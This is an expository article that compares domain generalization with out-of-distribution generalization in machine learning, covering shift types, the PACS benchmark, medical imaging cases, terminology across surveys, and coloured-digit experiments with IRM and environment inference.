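# Domain generalization and out-of-distribution generalization: how the two settings differ

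## Domains, distribution shift and the basic training problem

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is the aim of making a machine-learning model work on data distributed differently from its training data. Domain generalization usually means pursuing that aim with training data from several distinct sources, such as several hospitals, none of which is the setting where the model has to work. Many papers use the two terms as synonyms, which hides the practical question of whether keeping the sources separate during training helps a model on data from somewhere new.

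### Supervised learning and risk

In supervised learning, a training procedure receives examples, each consisting of an input $x$ and its correct label $y$: a chest X-ray and a diagnosis, say. It returns a function $f$ that predicts the label of a new input. A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ scores each prediction, and the simplest one gives 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The *risk* of $f$ is its expected loss over the distribution $P(X,Y)$ from which inputs and labels jointly come:

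$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

With the 0–1 loss, risk is the error rate. Researchers cannot compute risk exactly because they have only a sample from the distribution. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimization (ERM), therefore minimizes the average loss on the training examples. ERM assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption, for independent and identically distributed). If that holds and the sample is large enough for the kind of function in use, a low training error is good evidence of a low risk.

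In *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) define the OOD problem as one in which the test distribution differs from the training distribution and is unknown during training. A developer who knew the test distribution could collect matching examples, or give more weight to the training examples that resemble the test data. Without that knowledge, minimizing average training error produces a model that exploits any correlation that lowers the error, including correlations that will not hold elsewhere. Liu and colleagues note that models trained this way can do worse than random guessing under severe shifts.

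An early demonstration came from Torralba and Efros, who tested object recognition across standard image collections. As Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization*, recount, a classifier for people reached 99.6% on the collection that supplied its training images and 11.8% on another. The task had not changed. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the difference as an extra term. If $P$ is the training distribution and $Q$ the one met in use, then

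$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f).$$

This is true by definition, since $\Delta$ is the increase in risk when the distribution changes, but it shows why a larger sample from $P$ doesn't solve the problem. The extra data make the estimate of $R_P(f)$ more precise but provide no direct information about $\Delta$.

### Domains and pooled training

A *domain* is a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ of inputs and labels; some papers call it an "environment". Because the distribution is joint, two hospitals with identical scanners and patients are still two domains if their doctors diagnose by different rules. In practice, the people who build a dataset decide where one domain ends and the next begins. Among the datasets Zhou and colleagues list, a speech dataset treats each of 1,888 speakers as a domain, and a medical dataset has five domains, one per hospital.

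The domains that supply training data are the *source domains*, and the domain on which the model has to work is the *target domain*. Suppose there are $N$ source domains and that domain $i$ supplies $n_i$ examples $(x_{ij}, y_{ij})$. *Pooled training* looks for a single function that minimizes the average training error across all of them:

$$\hat f_{\text{pool}} = \arg\min_{f} \; \frac{\hat R_1(f) + \dots + \hat R_N(f)}{N}, \qquad \hat R_i(f) = \frac{\ell(f(x_{i1}), y_{i1}) + \dots + \ell(f(x_{i n_i}), y_{i n_i})}{n_i}.$$

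Here $\hat R_i(f)$ is the average loss on domain $i$, and the first fraction averages those losses over the domains. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) write the same objective as a double sum in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*. The learned function takes only the input $x$, so it treats an X-ray the same way whichever hospital it came from. The formula uses the domains only to give each one equal weight. Pooling all the examples instead weights each example equally, so a hospital with ten times as many images counts ten times as much. The two versions are the same when the domains are of equal size, and both are called ERM.

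With unlimited data and a flexible enough function, pooled training produces the best classifier for what Zhu and colleagues call the "average" domain. For each input, this classifier picks the label that is most probable in the mixture of all domains. How well it works at a new hospital depends on how that hospital's data differ from the mixture.

### Three ways in which domains differ

If a new domain may differ in any way whatever, then learning from the training set is arguably pointless, as Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, observe, because test performance can be arbitrarily poor. Progress needs some part of the distribution to hold still. Any joint distribution splits in two ways,

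$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y),$$

and the common names for shifts record which factor moves and which stays. The examples below imagine a diagnostic model that moves from hospital A to hospital B.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$, the inputs | $P(Y\mid X)$ | B's scanner produces grainier images, but a given image still warrants the same diagnosis |
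| Posterior drift | $P(Y\mid X)$, the label's dependence on the input | Nothing in particular | B's doctors use a stricter criterion and call some images healthy that A's doctors would call diseased |
| Label shift | $P(Y)$, the class proportions | $P(X\mid Y)$ | Fewer of B's patients have the disease, but it looks the same in those who do |

The vocabulary is not settled. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, use "concept shift" for a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, as do Liu and colleagues. Such a change can occur over time as well as between places. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy opacity on a chest X-ray, which might have been labelled "bacterial pneumonia" before 2020 and "COVID-19 pneumonia" afterwards. Abdelsamea and colleagues add *conditional shift*, in which $P(X\mid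 Y)$ changes because the disease itself looks different, for instance in another demographic group. They list scanner differences as a cause of both covariate and conditional shift. This is reasonable, because the names describe which factor a researcher assumes to be stable, and one physical cause can change several factors.

Label shift and posterior drift overlap more than the table suggests, because a change in class proportions usually changes $P(Y\mid X)$ too. Suppose a shadow appears in 80% of patients with a disease and 10% of patients without it. If half of all patients have the disease, Bayes' rule gives a patient with the shadow an 89% chance of having it. If only 5% have the disease, that chance is 30%. The best single guess for a patient with the shadow changes from "diseased" to "healthy", even though $P(X\mid Y)$ is the same in both cases. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*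 (2021) notes that, as an exception, covariate shift and label shift can hold at the same time when the input determines the label with certainty.

Under Zhu and colleagues' formal definition, a change in probabilities counts as posterior drift only if it changes the best classifier on a non-negligible share of inputs, and the correct choice must be reasonably clear-cut each time. If the 89% in the example had fallen only to 70%, "diseased" would still be the best guess, so a classifier judged on accuracy would not need to change.

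The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A developer can often correct label shift by recalibrating the model's outputs to the new prevalence, but *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that this works only if nothing else has shifted. Corrections designed for a change of scanner also fail when prevalence has changed. Scanner and prevalence changes can affect a model's outputs in similar ways, so a hospital that monitors only the outputs may not know which one has occurred.

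Data from different hospitals usually show several kinds of shift at once. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) took a mammogram model trained at Duke University and tested it on images from Emory University. Malignant masses appeared in 36 of the 78 images in the Duke test set and 27 of the 103 from Emory. GE machines produced 63 of the 78 Duke images, while Hologic machines produced all the Emory images. One radiologist labelled the edges of the masses (smooth, blurred or spiky) at Duke, while several did so at Emory. These differences in malignancy rate, machine and labelling are plausibly examples of label shift, covariate shift and posterior drift, respectively.

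On the task of classifying those edges, the model's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.63. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Two other models trained on the same images fell to 0.65 and 0.68, which suggests that the drop was not due to one model's design. A different share of positive cases does not by itself lower AUC, because AUC compares one positive with one negative at a time. Moffett and colleagues suspect that disagreement between radiologists played a significant role, but they cannot tell from their comparison how much each cause contributed.

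### PACS and the leave-one-domain-out test

Research on domain generalization has mostly used tidier data than mammograms. The running example here is PACS, an image collection that Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* and named after its four domains (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch). It contains 9,991 images in seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person), and every class appears in every domain. Earlier test collections consisted of photographs that differed in camera or composition. Li and colleagues argued that these were too easy. They also found them poorly motivated, because people who need more photographs can collect them, whereas some styles of art and drawing are inherently scarce.

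A researcher trains a model on three domains, tests it on the whole of the fourth, and repeats this until each domain has been the target once. Zhou and colleagues call this the *leave-one-domain-out* rule. "Unseen" is therefore relative to the round, since sketches are the target in one round and training data in the other three. Researchers usually report the average accuracy over the held-out domains, though some report the accuracy on the worst domain instead.

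Li and colleagues ran pooled training under this protocol with AlexNet, an early deep network for image recognition, which they had pretrained on photographs from ImageNet.

| Training domains | Held-out domain | Accuracy of pooled training |
|---|---|---|
| Art, cartoon, sketch | Photo | 87.7% |
| Photo, cartoon, sketch | Art painting | 63.3% |
| Photo, art, sketch | Cartoon | 63.1% |
| Photo, art, cartoon | Sketch | 54.1% |
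| | Average | 67.1% |

Photographs were by far the easiest target, as expected for a network first trained on photographs. Li and colleagues measured the difficulty of PACS as a whole by comparing training on the other domains with training on the target domain itself. Training on the other domains lowered performance by an average of 20.2% on PACS, compared with 10.0% on VLCS, a collection built from four sets of photographs.

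Zhu and colleagues have since surpassed those accuracies using a large version of CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text. They left the model unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its output, pooling data from the three source domains. Average accuracy on the held-out domain was 98.6%. The same method with a small version of DINOv2, another pretrained image model, gave 87.6%, so the score depends heavily on the choice of pretrained model.

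PACS also covers only some kinds of shift. A picture of a dog is labeled "dog" in any style, so one classifier can in principle be right in all four domains. Zhu and colleagues use PACS for this reason, as a case with little or no posterior drift. Success on PACS is evidence that a method copes with changes in appearance, but very weak evidence of how the method would perform in a hospital whose doctors have changed the diagnostic criterion.

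### Two neighbouring problems

*Domain adaptation* means training a model for one particular target domain when some data from that domain, usually unlabelled, are available. On PACS, a researcher preparing a model for sketches could train it on unlabelled sketches, which is not allowed in domain generalization.

*OOD detection* has a different goal from OOD generalization. It flags unfamiliar inputs so that the system can decline to answer or pass the case to a person, rather than trying to predict well on them. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) illustrates the difference with a driving example. Generalization means that a model trained in sunny weather still recognizes a car in the snow. If a deer appears and "deer" was not a training class, every label the model can give is wrong, so the system should detect the unfamiliar input and reject it.

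Research on generalization and research on detection are usually distinguished by whether the set of labels changes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) assigns shifts that leave the classes unchanged mainly to generalization, and the arrival of new classes to detection. The division is not strict, since Liu and colleagues describe detection research as concerned with samples from unseen distributions generally, and only some of it with new classes. The goals still differ. If the input is a sketch of a giraffe, a detector trained on photographs could succeed by flagging the sketch as unfamiliar, whereas the PACS test gives credit only for the answer "giraffe".

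## How researchers use the two terms

The terms "domain generalization" and "OOD generalization" came into use in partly separate research communities, and researchers relate them in at least five ways. They disagree mostly about how many source domains there are, whether training uses domain labels, and whether any target data are available. A *domain label* records which source domain a training example came from. In PACS, a drawing of a horse has the class label "horse" and the domain label "sketch".

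### Where the names came from

Blanchard, Lee and Scott posed the problem of domain generalization in 2011, and Muandet and colleagues coined the term in 2013. Zhou and colleagues trace the problem to flow cytometry, a laboratory technique that measures properties of the cells in a blood sample. An expert then sorts the cells into types, such as lymphocytes and non-lymphocytes, which is slow. A classifier trained on earlier patients could do the sorting, but the measurements are distributed differently from one patient to the next, so the classifier does badly on new patients. Collecting training data from each new patient is impractical. Each patient is a domain, and the laboratory already has data from many patients when a new one arrives.

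The word "environment" came from research on causality. According to *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), that field calls domain generalization "learning from multiple environments"; the paper cites Peters and colleagues (2016) and Arjovsky and colleagues (2019). The 2019 work introduced invariant risk minimization, a training method that looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Researchers who built on it often described their subject as OOD generalization. Krueger and colleagues, for example, used that phrase in the title of a 2021 paper, although their method also trains on several environments. By then, researchers could use either name for work on several labelled training domains.

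The term "domain generalization" suggests that the training data come from distinct domains, whereas "out of distribution" describes only how the test data relate to the training data.

### Synonyms, or a goal and a way to reach it

The simplest usage treats the terms as interchangeable. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, write "domain generalization (DG), *i.e.*, out-of-distribution generalization". Their formal definition starts from $M$ source domains with distributions $P^1, \dots, P^M$, no two of them the same. The task is to find a function $h$ that solves

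$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P^{\text{test}}}\,[\ell(h(x),y)], \qquad P^{\text{test}} \neq P^i \text{ for every } i,$$

without access to the test domain during training. Since Wang and colleagues allow "one or several" source domains, $M$ can be 1. The definition then matches the one that Liu and colleagues give for OOD generalization, so the two terms really do coincide when there is one source. The drawback of treating them as synonyms is that "domain generalization" no longer tells a reader whether the training data came from several sources.

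Other researchers treat OOD generalization as the goal and domain generalization as a way of reaching it. Zhou and colleagues write that domain generalization "aims to achieve OOD generalization by using only source data". *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* also names OOD generalization as the goal. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, list domain generalization, which they describe as drawing on multiple training domains, alongside three other approaches:

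- Distributionally robust optimization trains for the worst case among a set of possible distributions.
- Invariant learning looks for relations that hold throughout varied training data.
- Stable learning gives some examples more weight than others in order to remove correlations between input variables.

On this view, a team that trains on one large dataset with a worst-case objective is pursuing OOD generalization but not domain generalization. Zhou and colleagues might not agree, because they accept a single source domain for domain generalization. The four approaches also overlap. For example, invariant risk minimization is a form of invariant learning that trains on several domains. The list probably describes research communities better than it describes exclusive categories.

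Creager (2023) explains in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* why training on several domains might help. He calls OOD generalization "an exceedingly ambitious goal", since no one can ensure that a model will behave as expected in a setting they know nothing about. Domain generalization makes the goal more tractable because the developer collects training examples from several domains and labels each one with its origin. If a feature predicts the class in some domains but not in others, the labels make it possible to notice this and leave the feature out. For this to work, the training domains must differ from one another in much the same way as they differ from the target, which Creager says one can only hope for.

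### Domain labels as the dividing line

Liu and colleagues use OOD generalization as an umbrella term and call domain generalization "a popular branch of methodology" within it. These methods assume heterogeneous training data and use domain labels to learn a model that is invariant across domains. OOD generalization also includes methods that work on a single dataset not divided into domains, some of which learn features without class labels.

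Pooled training ignores domain labels, so it is not a domain generalization method if using them is essential. Yet it is the standard baseline in domain generalization research. The two positions are compatible if Liu and colleagues are classifying *methods* while Wang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues are defining a *problem*. The data determine the problem, whether or not a method uses all the information in the data.

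The requirement for domain labels is hard to apply even as a rule for methods. Creager describes domain generalization as a setting in which the learning algorithm receives domain labels, but he also calls it the central focus of a chapter on learning without them. His procedure, environment inference, searches for a way to split an undivided training set into groups that expose unreliable features, then passes those groups to a method that requires domain labels. Creager tested this on images of digits in which colour predicted the label during training but had the opposite relation to it at test time. Training with the inferred groups gave higher test accuracy than invariant risk minimization achieved with the domain labels supplied by the test's designers. The procedure relies on distinctions between domains, even though it is not given domain labels.

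### One source domain or several

In their July 2025 survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues write that the "only difference" between the two settings is that domain generalization uses multiple training datasets from different domains. They describe OOD generalization as the more generic term and say that both aim to work on unseen domains by capturing "domain-agnostic representations", meaning features that do not depend on the domain.

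The first claim conflicts with an established line of research, *single-source domain generalization*, which uses only one source domain. With PACS, for example, a model would train on photos alone and be tested on art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Zhou and colleagues recognize both single-source and multi-source settings, as do Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues (2023) in their survey of work on microscope images of tissue, *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology*. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) still defines the problem as learning from one labelled source domain to perform well on several unseen target domains.

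Tamang and colleagues do not keep to their own criterion either. In the paragraph with the "only difference" remark, they say that domain generalization uses data from "one or several source domains". They cite Spratling (2023), *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, for the remark. In the 2025 revision of that paper, Spratling calls the two tasks closely related and says that domain generalization "typically employs multiple training data-sets". "Typically" is accurate, since Zhou and colleagues report that most research has used several sources. The qualifier "single-source" also suggests that readers expect several sources by default, since authors would hardly need it otherwise.

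The claim about a shared objective is also too strong. Tamang and colleagues' own list of popular domain generalization methods includes three that do not require features to be independent of the domain:

- Pooled training only minimizes average error.
- Mixup trains on blends of two examples and their labels.
- SWAD averages a network's weights over different points in training, favouring regions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

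Any of these may produce features that vary little between domains, but their objectives do not require this. The 2011 formulation departs further from the description, because its classifier receives information about the inputs of the test domain. Learning domain-agnostic features is therefore only one strategy for generalizing to new domains.

Some authors associate the term "OOD" with the single-source case. Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, write that domain generalization "always assumes multiple (rather than one) domains are available for training". They call their own problem, which has one source domain and many unseen target domains, an "Out-of-Distribution (OOD) generalization problem". *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (2021) makes the same argument, and the "out-of-domain" in its title can also be abbreviated OOD.

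*A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) reports that "some prior works" regard single-source domain generalization as an OOD generalization problem, but cites only Qiao and colleagues as an example. Qiao and colleagues say that models may break down on OOD test domains and that training on several domains "somehow alleviates this issue", so they evidently think the OOD problem also arises with several sources. Their work therefore does not show that anyone reserves the term "OOD generalization" for the single-source setting.

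The association has a plausible explanation, however. Zhou and colleagues link the single-source setting to research on "OOD robustness", which they describe as the study of how models perform on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones. Jahanifar and colleagues make the same link. Robustness researchers usually start with one ordinary training set and have no separate source domains to name.

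### Whether target data may be used

When "OOD generalization" is used as an umbrella term, its boundary with domain adaptation is unclear. Liu and colleagues say the test distribution "remains unknown during the training phase", but they also describe domain adaptation as a case of OOD generalization with some prior knowledge of the test distribution. That knowledge may come from unlabelled or labelled test data.

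Unlabelled data alone might be compatible with the definition. Unlabelled sketches show what the inputs look like but not which label belongs to which drawing, so part of the target distribution remains unknown. Labelled sketches supply that part. Liu and colleagues could reply that the distribution is still unknown because a finite sample never reveals it completely. But then the word "unknown" would exclude almost nothing, because every developer who trains on target data has only a finite sample.

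Other surveys separate the two problems by access to target data. Yu and colleagues distinguish domain adaptation, which uses test data, from developing algorithms for cases where test data are "totally unknown". Jahanifar and colleagues say the "only difference" between domain adaptation and domain generalization is the availability of some target data. Tamang and colleagues use the same phrase for a different distinction.

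The choice of term affects how readers interpret results. Suppose one model reaches 80% on PACS sketches after training on photos, art and cartoons, and another reaches 85% after also training on unlabelled sketches. This comparison does not show that the second training method would do better on a style with no images available for training. If both results appear under the heading "OOD generalization", a reader may not notice that only the second model trained on sketches.

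### What counts as out of distribution

Spratling doubts that the term "OOD" is useful when the classes stay the same. He cites the view that all data outside the training set are OOD for the classifier, and concludes that the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data is "necessarily arbitrary". He also points out that an image's distance from the training data is a poor guide to how hard it is to classify. Two photographs of one object from different angles can differ greatly pixel by pixel and both be easy to recognize. An image with tiny adversarial changes can be almost identical to a training image and still be misclassified.

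His first point partly confuses examples with distributions. A new photograph taken with the same camera, of the same subjects, and selected by the same process comes from the training distribution even though it was not in the training set. He is right, though, that researchers rarely know the distributions. In practice, they call a test set OOD because of how someone collected or altered it.

Authors also disagree about which changes OOD generalization covers. Spratling limits it to changes in the inputs, with the classes staying the same. Liu and colleagues also include changes in how the label depends on the input. Some researchers use "domain generalization" even when the classes change. Zhou and colleagues call this *heterogeneous* domain generalization and give the example of person re-identification, in which a system matches images of the same person from different cameras. The test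 images show different people from the training images, so the system compares images directly instead of choosing from a fixed list of names. Li, Hsu and colleagues say that domain generalization in general aims to keep a model's predictive ability "even on unseen classes". They cite Wang and colleagues for this, but Wang and colleagues say that training and test data generally have the same classes.

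### Familiar groups in new proportions

*Subpopulation shift*, in which the test data contain the same groups as the training data but in different proportions, is the clearest case of OOD generalization without domain generalization. WILDS, a collection of ten datasets that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2021 to study shifts found in real applications, separates this case from domain generalization. In its domain generalization problems, the test domains are disjoint from the training domains. For example, a model might train on images from some hospitals and be tested on images from another.

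Suppose there are $G$ groups with distributions $P_1, \dots, P_G$. Group $g$ makes up a share $\alpha_g$ of the training data and $\beta_g$ of the test data:

$$P_{\text{train}} = \alpha_1 P_1 + \dots + \alpha_G P_G, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \beta_1 P_1 + \dots + \beta_G P_G.$$

A diagnostic model might err on 5% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. If 90% of the patients in the training distribution are younger, its overall error rate is $0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 7.5\%$. At a clinic where 80% of patients are older, the error rate is $0.2 \times 5\% + 0.8 \times 30\% = 25\%$. The error rate more than triples even though the model is no worse on either group and the clinic has no new kind of patient.

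In this setting a developer can limit the damage without knowing the new proportions. The overall risk is a weighted average of the risks on the groups, so it cannot exceed the largest of them:

$$R_{\text{test}}(f) = \beta_1 R_1(f) + \dots + \beta_G R_G(f) \;\le\; \max_g R_g(f).$$

In the example, the error rate cannot rise above 30% whatever the mix of patients. Reducing the error on the worst group lowers that ceiling, so accuracy on the worst group is worth reporting. Yu and colleagues describe it as the usual focus of subpopulation shift datasets. The ceiling does not apply to a new domain. The error rate at a third hospital may fall outside the range of the first two, because its images may look like neither hospital's.

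Yu and colleagues add that subpopulation shift datasets are typically unbalanced on purpose, so that the largest group contains an obvious *spurious* correlation, one that fails in other groups. If most waterbirds in a training set appear in front of water, for example, a classifier can do well on average by looking at the background and then fail on waterbirds photographed on land. Domain generalization datasets tend to have more similar amounts of data in each domain. The concern with the worst group is evident in Creager's use of worst-group accuracy to judge his results on CivilComments, a WILDS dataset for recognizing toxic online comments.

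Subpopulation shift satisfies Liu and colleagues' definition of OOD generalization, since the test distribution differs from the training distribution and the developer does not know the new proportions. But it does not involve an unseen domain in the ordinary sense, which makes it hard to treat the two terms as synonyms. Wang and colleagues' formal definition does not resolve this problem, because it requires the test distribution to differ from each source distribution taken separately. A half-and-half mixture of photos and sketches differs from photos alone and from sketches alone, so it meets this condition even if the model trained on exactly that mixture. WILDS requires test domains to be absent from training, which is closer to what researchers usually mean by "unseen".

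Dataset builders choose the domain boundaries and so determine whether a test domain counts as absent from training. Zhou and colleagues list a collection of 523,846 images divided into 80 domains by time and geographical region. If a model trains on earlier years and is tested on later ones, every combination of year and region in the test is new. But if region alone defined the domains, the same test could contain only familiar regions, perhaps in new proportions. The same images could therefore test a model on new domains, on familiar domains in new proportions, or on both at once.

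### The definitions used from here on

The table compares the usages by what they require or allow. "DG" stands for domain generalization.

| Usage | Training data | Domain labels | Target data during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms (Wang and colleagues) | One or several source domains | Not required | None |
| Goal and means (Zhou and colleagues; Yu and colleagues) | One or several source domains for Zhou and colleagues; several for Yu and colleagues | Not required | None |
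| Umbrella and branch (Liu and colleagues) | Varied data for DG; no fixed structure for OOD generalization | Used in DG; optional otherwise | None for DG; OOD generalization has an unknown test distribution, yet includes domain adaptation |
| "Only difference" (Tamang and colleagues) | Several datasets for DG, although they also allow one source | Not part of the distinction | None for DG |
| OOD as a name for the single-source problem (Qiao and colleagues) | Several source domains for DG; one for the problem they call OOD generalization | Unnecessary with one source | None |
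| Working definition | Several source domains for DG; any number for OOD generalization | May be used or ignored | None |

From here on, *OOD generalization* means good performance on a test distribution that differs from the training distribution and is unknown during training. *Domain generalization* means training on several source domains, with no data from the target domain, to achieve OOD generalization. Pooled training on photos, art paintings and cartoons is therefore a domain generalization method when the target is sketches, even though it ignores the domain labels. Training on photos alone is always called single-source domain generalization here. Subpopulation shift is an OOD problem but not a domain generalization problem. Domain adaptation is neither, because it uses data from the target domain.

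## What separate source domains reveal that pooled data hide

Keeping source domains separate can help only if comparing them provides information that the pooled data lack. A standard test in this field, which uses coloured handwritten digits, lets us calculate how much that information helps.

### Coloured digits

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) gave greyscale images of the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and images of the digits 5 to 9 the label 1. They then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so a digit's shape matches its label only 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each image red or green. In the source domains, red usually goes with label 1 and green with label 0. This pairing holds for 90% of images in one source domain and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the target domain. For any given label, whether the colour matches does not depend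 on whether the shape does.

If the two source domains are equally large, colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled data. A classifier that sees both clues should weigh each one by its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

$$\text{colour: } \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.73, \qquad \text{shape: } \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} \approx 1.10.$$

Colour has a larger weight than shape, so the best rule for the pooled data always gives the label that colour suggests, even when shape suggests another. That rule is right on 85% of the source data but only 10% of the target data. A rule based on shape would be right on 75% of each.

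| Data | Shape is right | Colour is right | Colour is right when the two conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source domain 1 | 75% | 90% | 75% |
| Source domain 2 | 75% | 80% | 57% |
| Both sources pooled | 75% | 85% | 65% |
| Target domain | 75% | 10% | 4% |

Training on either source domain alone leads to the same rule, which is to follow colour, because colour is usually right when it disagrees with shape. Only comparing the two domains provides evidence against colour, whose reliability changes from 90% to 80% while that of shape stays at 75%. The comparison has to use probabilities, since the best decision for every image is the same in both domains, and by Zhu and colleagues' definition there is no posterior drift between them.

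Pooling removes evidence of how domains differ. An average of 85% could come from domains at 90% and 80%, or from two domains at 85%. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers often discard this information on purpose. The handwritten digits in their experiment originally came from different writers under different conditions, but the compilers of the popular version of the dataset shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers.

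Domain labels show that colour is unstable, but not how it will behave in the target domain. Someone who knew that the colours were reversed there could reverse the colour rule and be right 90% of the time. Without that knowledge, shape is the better choice, but this assumes that a clue that is equally reliable in both source domains will be just as reliable in the target domain.

In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, a neural network trained on pooled data reached 87.4% accuracy on the source domains but only 17.1% on the target. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which uses the domain labels, reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only greyscale images reached 73.0% on the target, so IRM achieved most of the accuracy available from shape alone. The experiment favours methods that use domain labels, because its designers made colour a stronger clue to the class than shape in the source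 domains, then reversed the colour clue in the target.

### Inferring domains when the labels are missing

Suppose that someone has shuffled the two source domains together and lost the record of which image came from where. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed environment inference, the procedure that Creager's thesis later took up. It has three steps:

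1. Train a reference model on the pooled data. With the coloured digits, this model relies mainly on colour.
2. Keep that model fixed and search for a division of the training examples into two groups in which the same output goes with different labels. If $\Phi(x)$ is the model's output, the search makes $\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)]$ differ as much as possible between the groups.
3. Train a new model as if the groups were the domains.

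Creager and colleagues prove that, for a reference model based only on colour, the best division puts the images whose colour agrees with the label in one group and the rest in the other. Colour is then right 100% of the time in the first group and 0% in the second, while shape is right 75% of the time in both because its errors are unrelated to those of colour. The inferred groups do not match the original domains, where colour is right 90% and 80% of the time, but they make it far clearer that colour is unreliable.

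That helps explain why IRM reached 68.4% on the target with inferred groups and 65.5% with the original domain labels, while pooled training reached 13.8%. The 2.9-point gap between the inferred groups and the original labels is about as large as the variation between runs, so the safer conclusion is that they worked equally well.

The procedure also helped on Waterbirds, an image collection that places land birds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A model trained on the pooled data classified 97.3% of test images correctly overall, but only 60.3% in the worst group. Creager and colleagues inferred two groups and trained a model to do well on whichever was worse. This raised worst-group accuracy to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for a model trained with the true group labels. A partly trained reference model worked better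 than a fully trained one. Creager and colleagues suspect that networks learn easy features such as background colour early, so a partly trained model relies more on the background.

On CivilComments, the dataset of toxic comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for a model trained with group labels. The method behind this gain did not use group labels in training, but Creager and colleagues tuned every method by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels for those data.

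Environment inference depends on what the reference model has learned. To test this, Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels in the coloured digits. With more than 20% flipped, colour is clearly the stronger clue, and environment inference matched or beat IRM with the original domain labels. With fewer than 10% flipped, shape is the stronger clue, so pooled training learns shape and does well. Environment inference then fails because it divides the images by whether *shape* agrees with the label, and the new model learns to ignore shape. When they substituted a reference model programmed to use colour, the procedure worked at every noise level, but this fix requires knowing in advance that colour is the problem.

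### Why pooled data alone cannot identify the stable feature

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that no algorithm can avoid needing such knowledge. Their argument compares two possible worlds, each with two equally large source domains:

| | Shape is right | Colour is right | Stable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape-stable world | 75% and 75% | 90% and 80% | Shape |
| Colour-stable world | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% | Colour |

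In both worlds, shape is right in 75% of the pooled data and colour in 85%. The full pooled distributions also match. Within each domain, the errors of shape and colour are independent given the label, and they stay independent in the mixture because only one of the two features changes between domains. In either world, both features are therefore right with probability $0.75 \times 0.85 = 0.6375$, only colour with probability 0.2125, only shape with probability 0.1125, and neither with probability 0.0375.

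An algorithm that receives only pooled images and class labels therefore has the same evidence in both worlds, however many examples it gets. Suppose the unstable feature is right only 10% of the time in each world's target domain. A model that uses shape scores 75% in the shape-stable world and 10% in the colour-stable world. A model that uses colour scores 10% in the shape-stable world and 85% in the colour-stable world. Choosing between the two features at random gives average scores of 42.5% and 47.5%, which are worse than guessing the class. Domain labels make the worlds easy to tell apart, because the reliability of colour varies between source domains in the shape-stable world, while that of shape varies in the colour-stable world.

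Lin and colleagues ran this comparison by building a second set of coloured digits in which colour is the stable feature. The table gives accuracy on the target domain.

| Training method | Domain labels | Shape-stable digits | Colour-stable digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Pooled training on the stable feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

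Only IRM with domain labels did well on both without prior information about which feature was stable. Environment inference did even worse on the colour-stable digits than pooled training, because it removed the feature the model should have kept.

Their general theorem states that, for any pooled distribution containing a spurious feature, some other process with a different set of stable features could have produced the same data. A method may still succeed on a particular dataset, but its success depends on an assumption. Creager and colleagues' method assumes that a model trained on the pooled data relies on the spurious feature. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) describes a method that finds domains by clustering the data. According to Lin and colleagues, this method needs spurious features to vary more between clusters than stable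 ones do. Such assumptions may be reasonable for photographs, where backgrounds are often easier to learn than animals, but the pooled data cannot confirm them.

Extra information about each example can sometimes replace domain labels. Lin and colleagues' own method learns to divide the data by a recorded variable $Z$, such as the date or place of collection. It has two requirements:

- Once the stable features are known, $Z$ must provide no further information about the label.
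- For every spurious feature, some division based on $Z$ must change its relation to the label.

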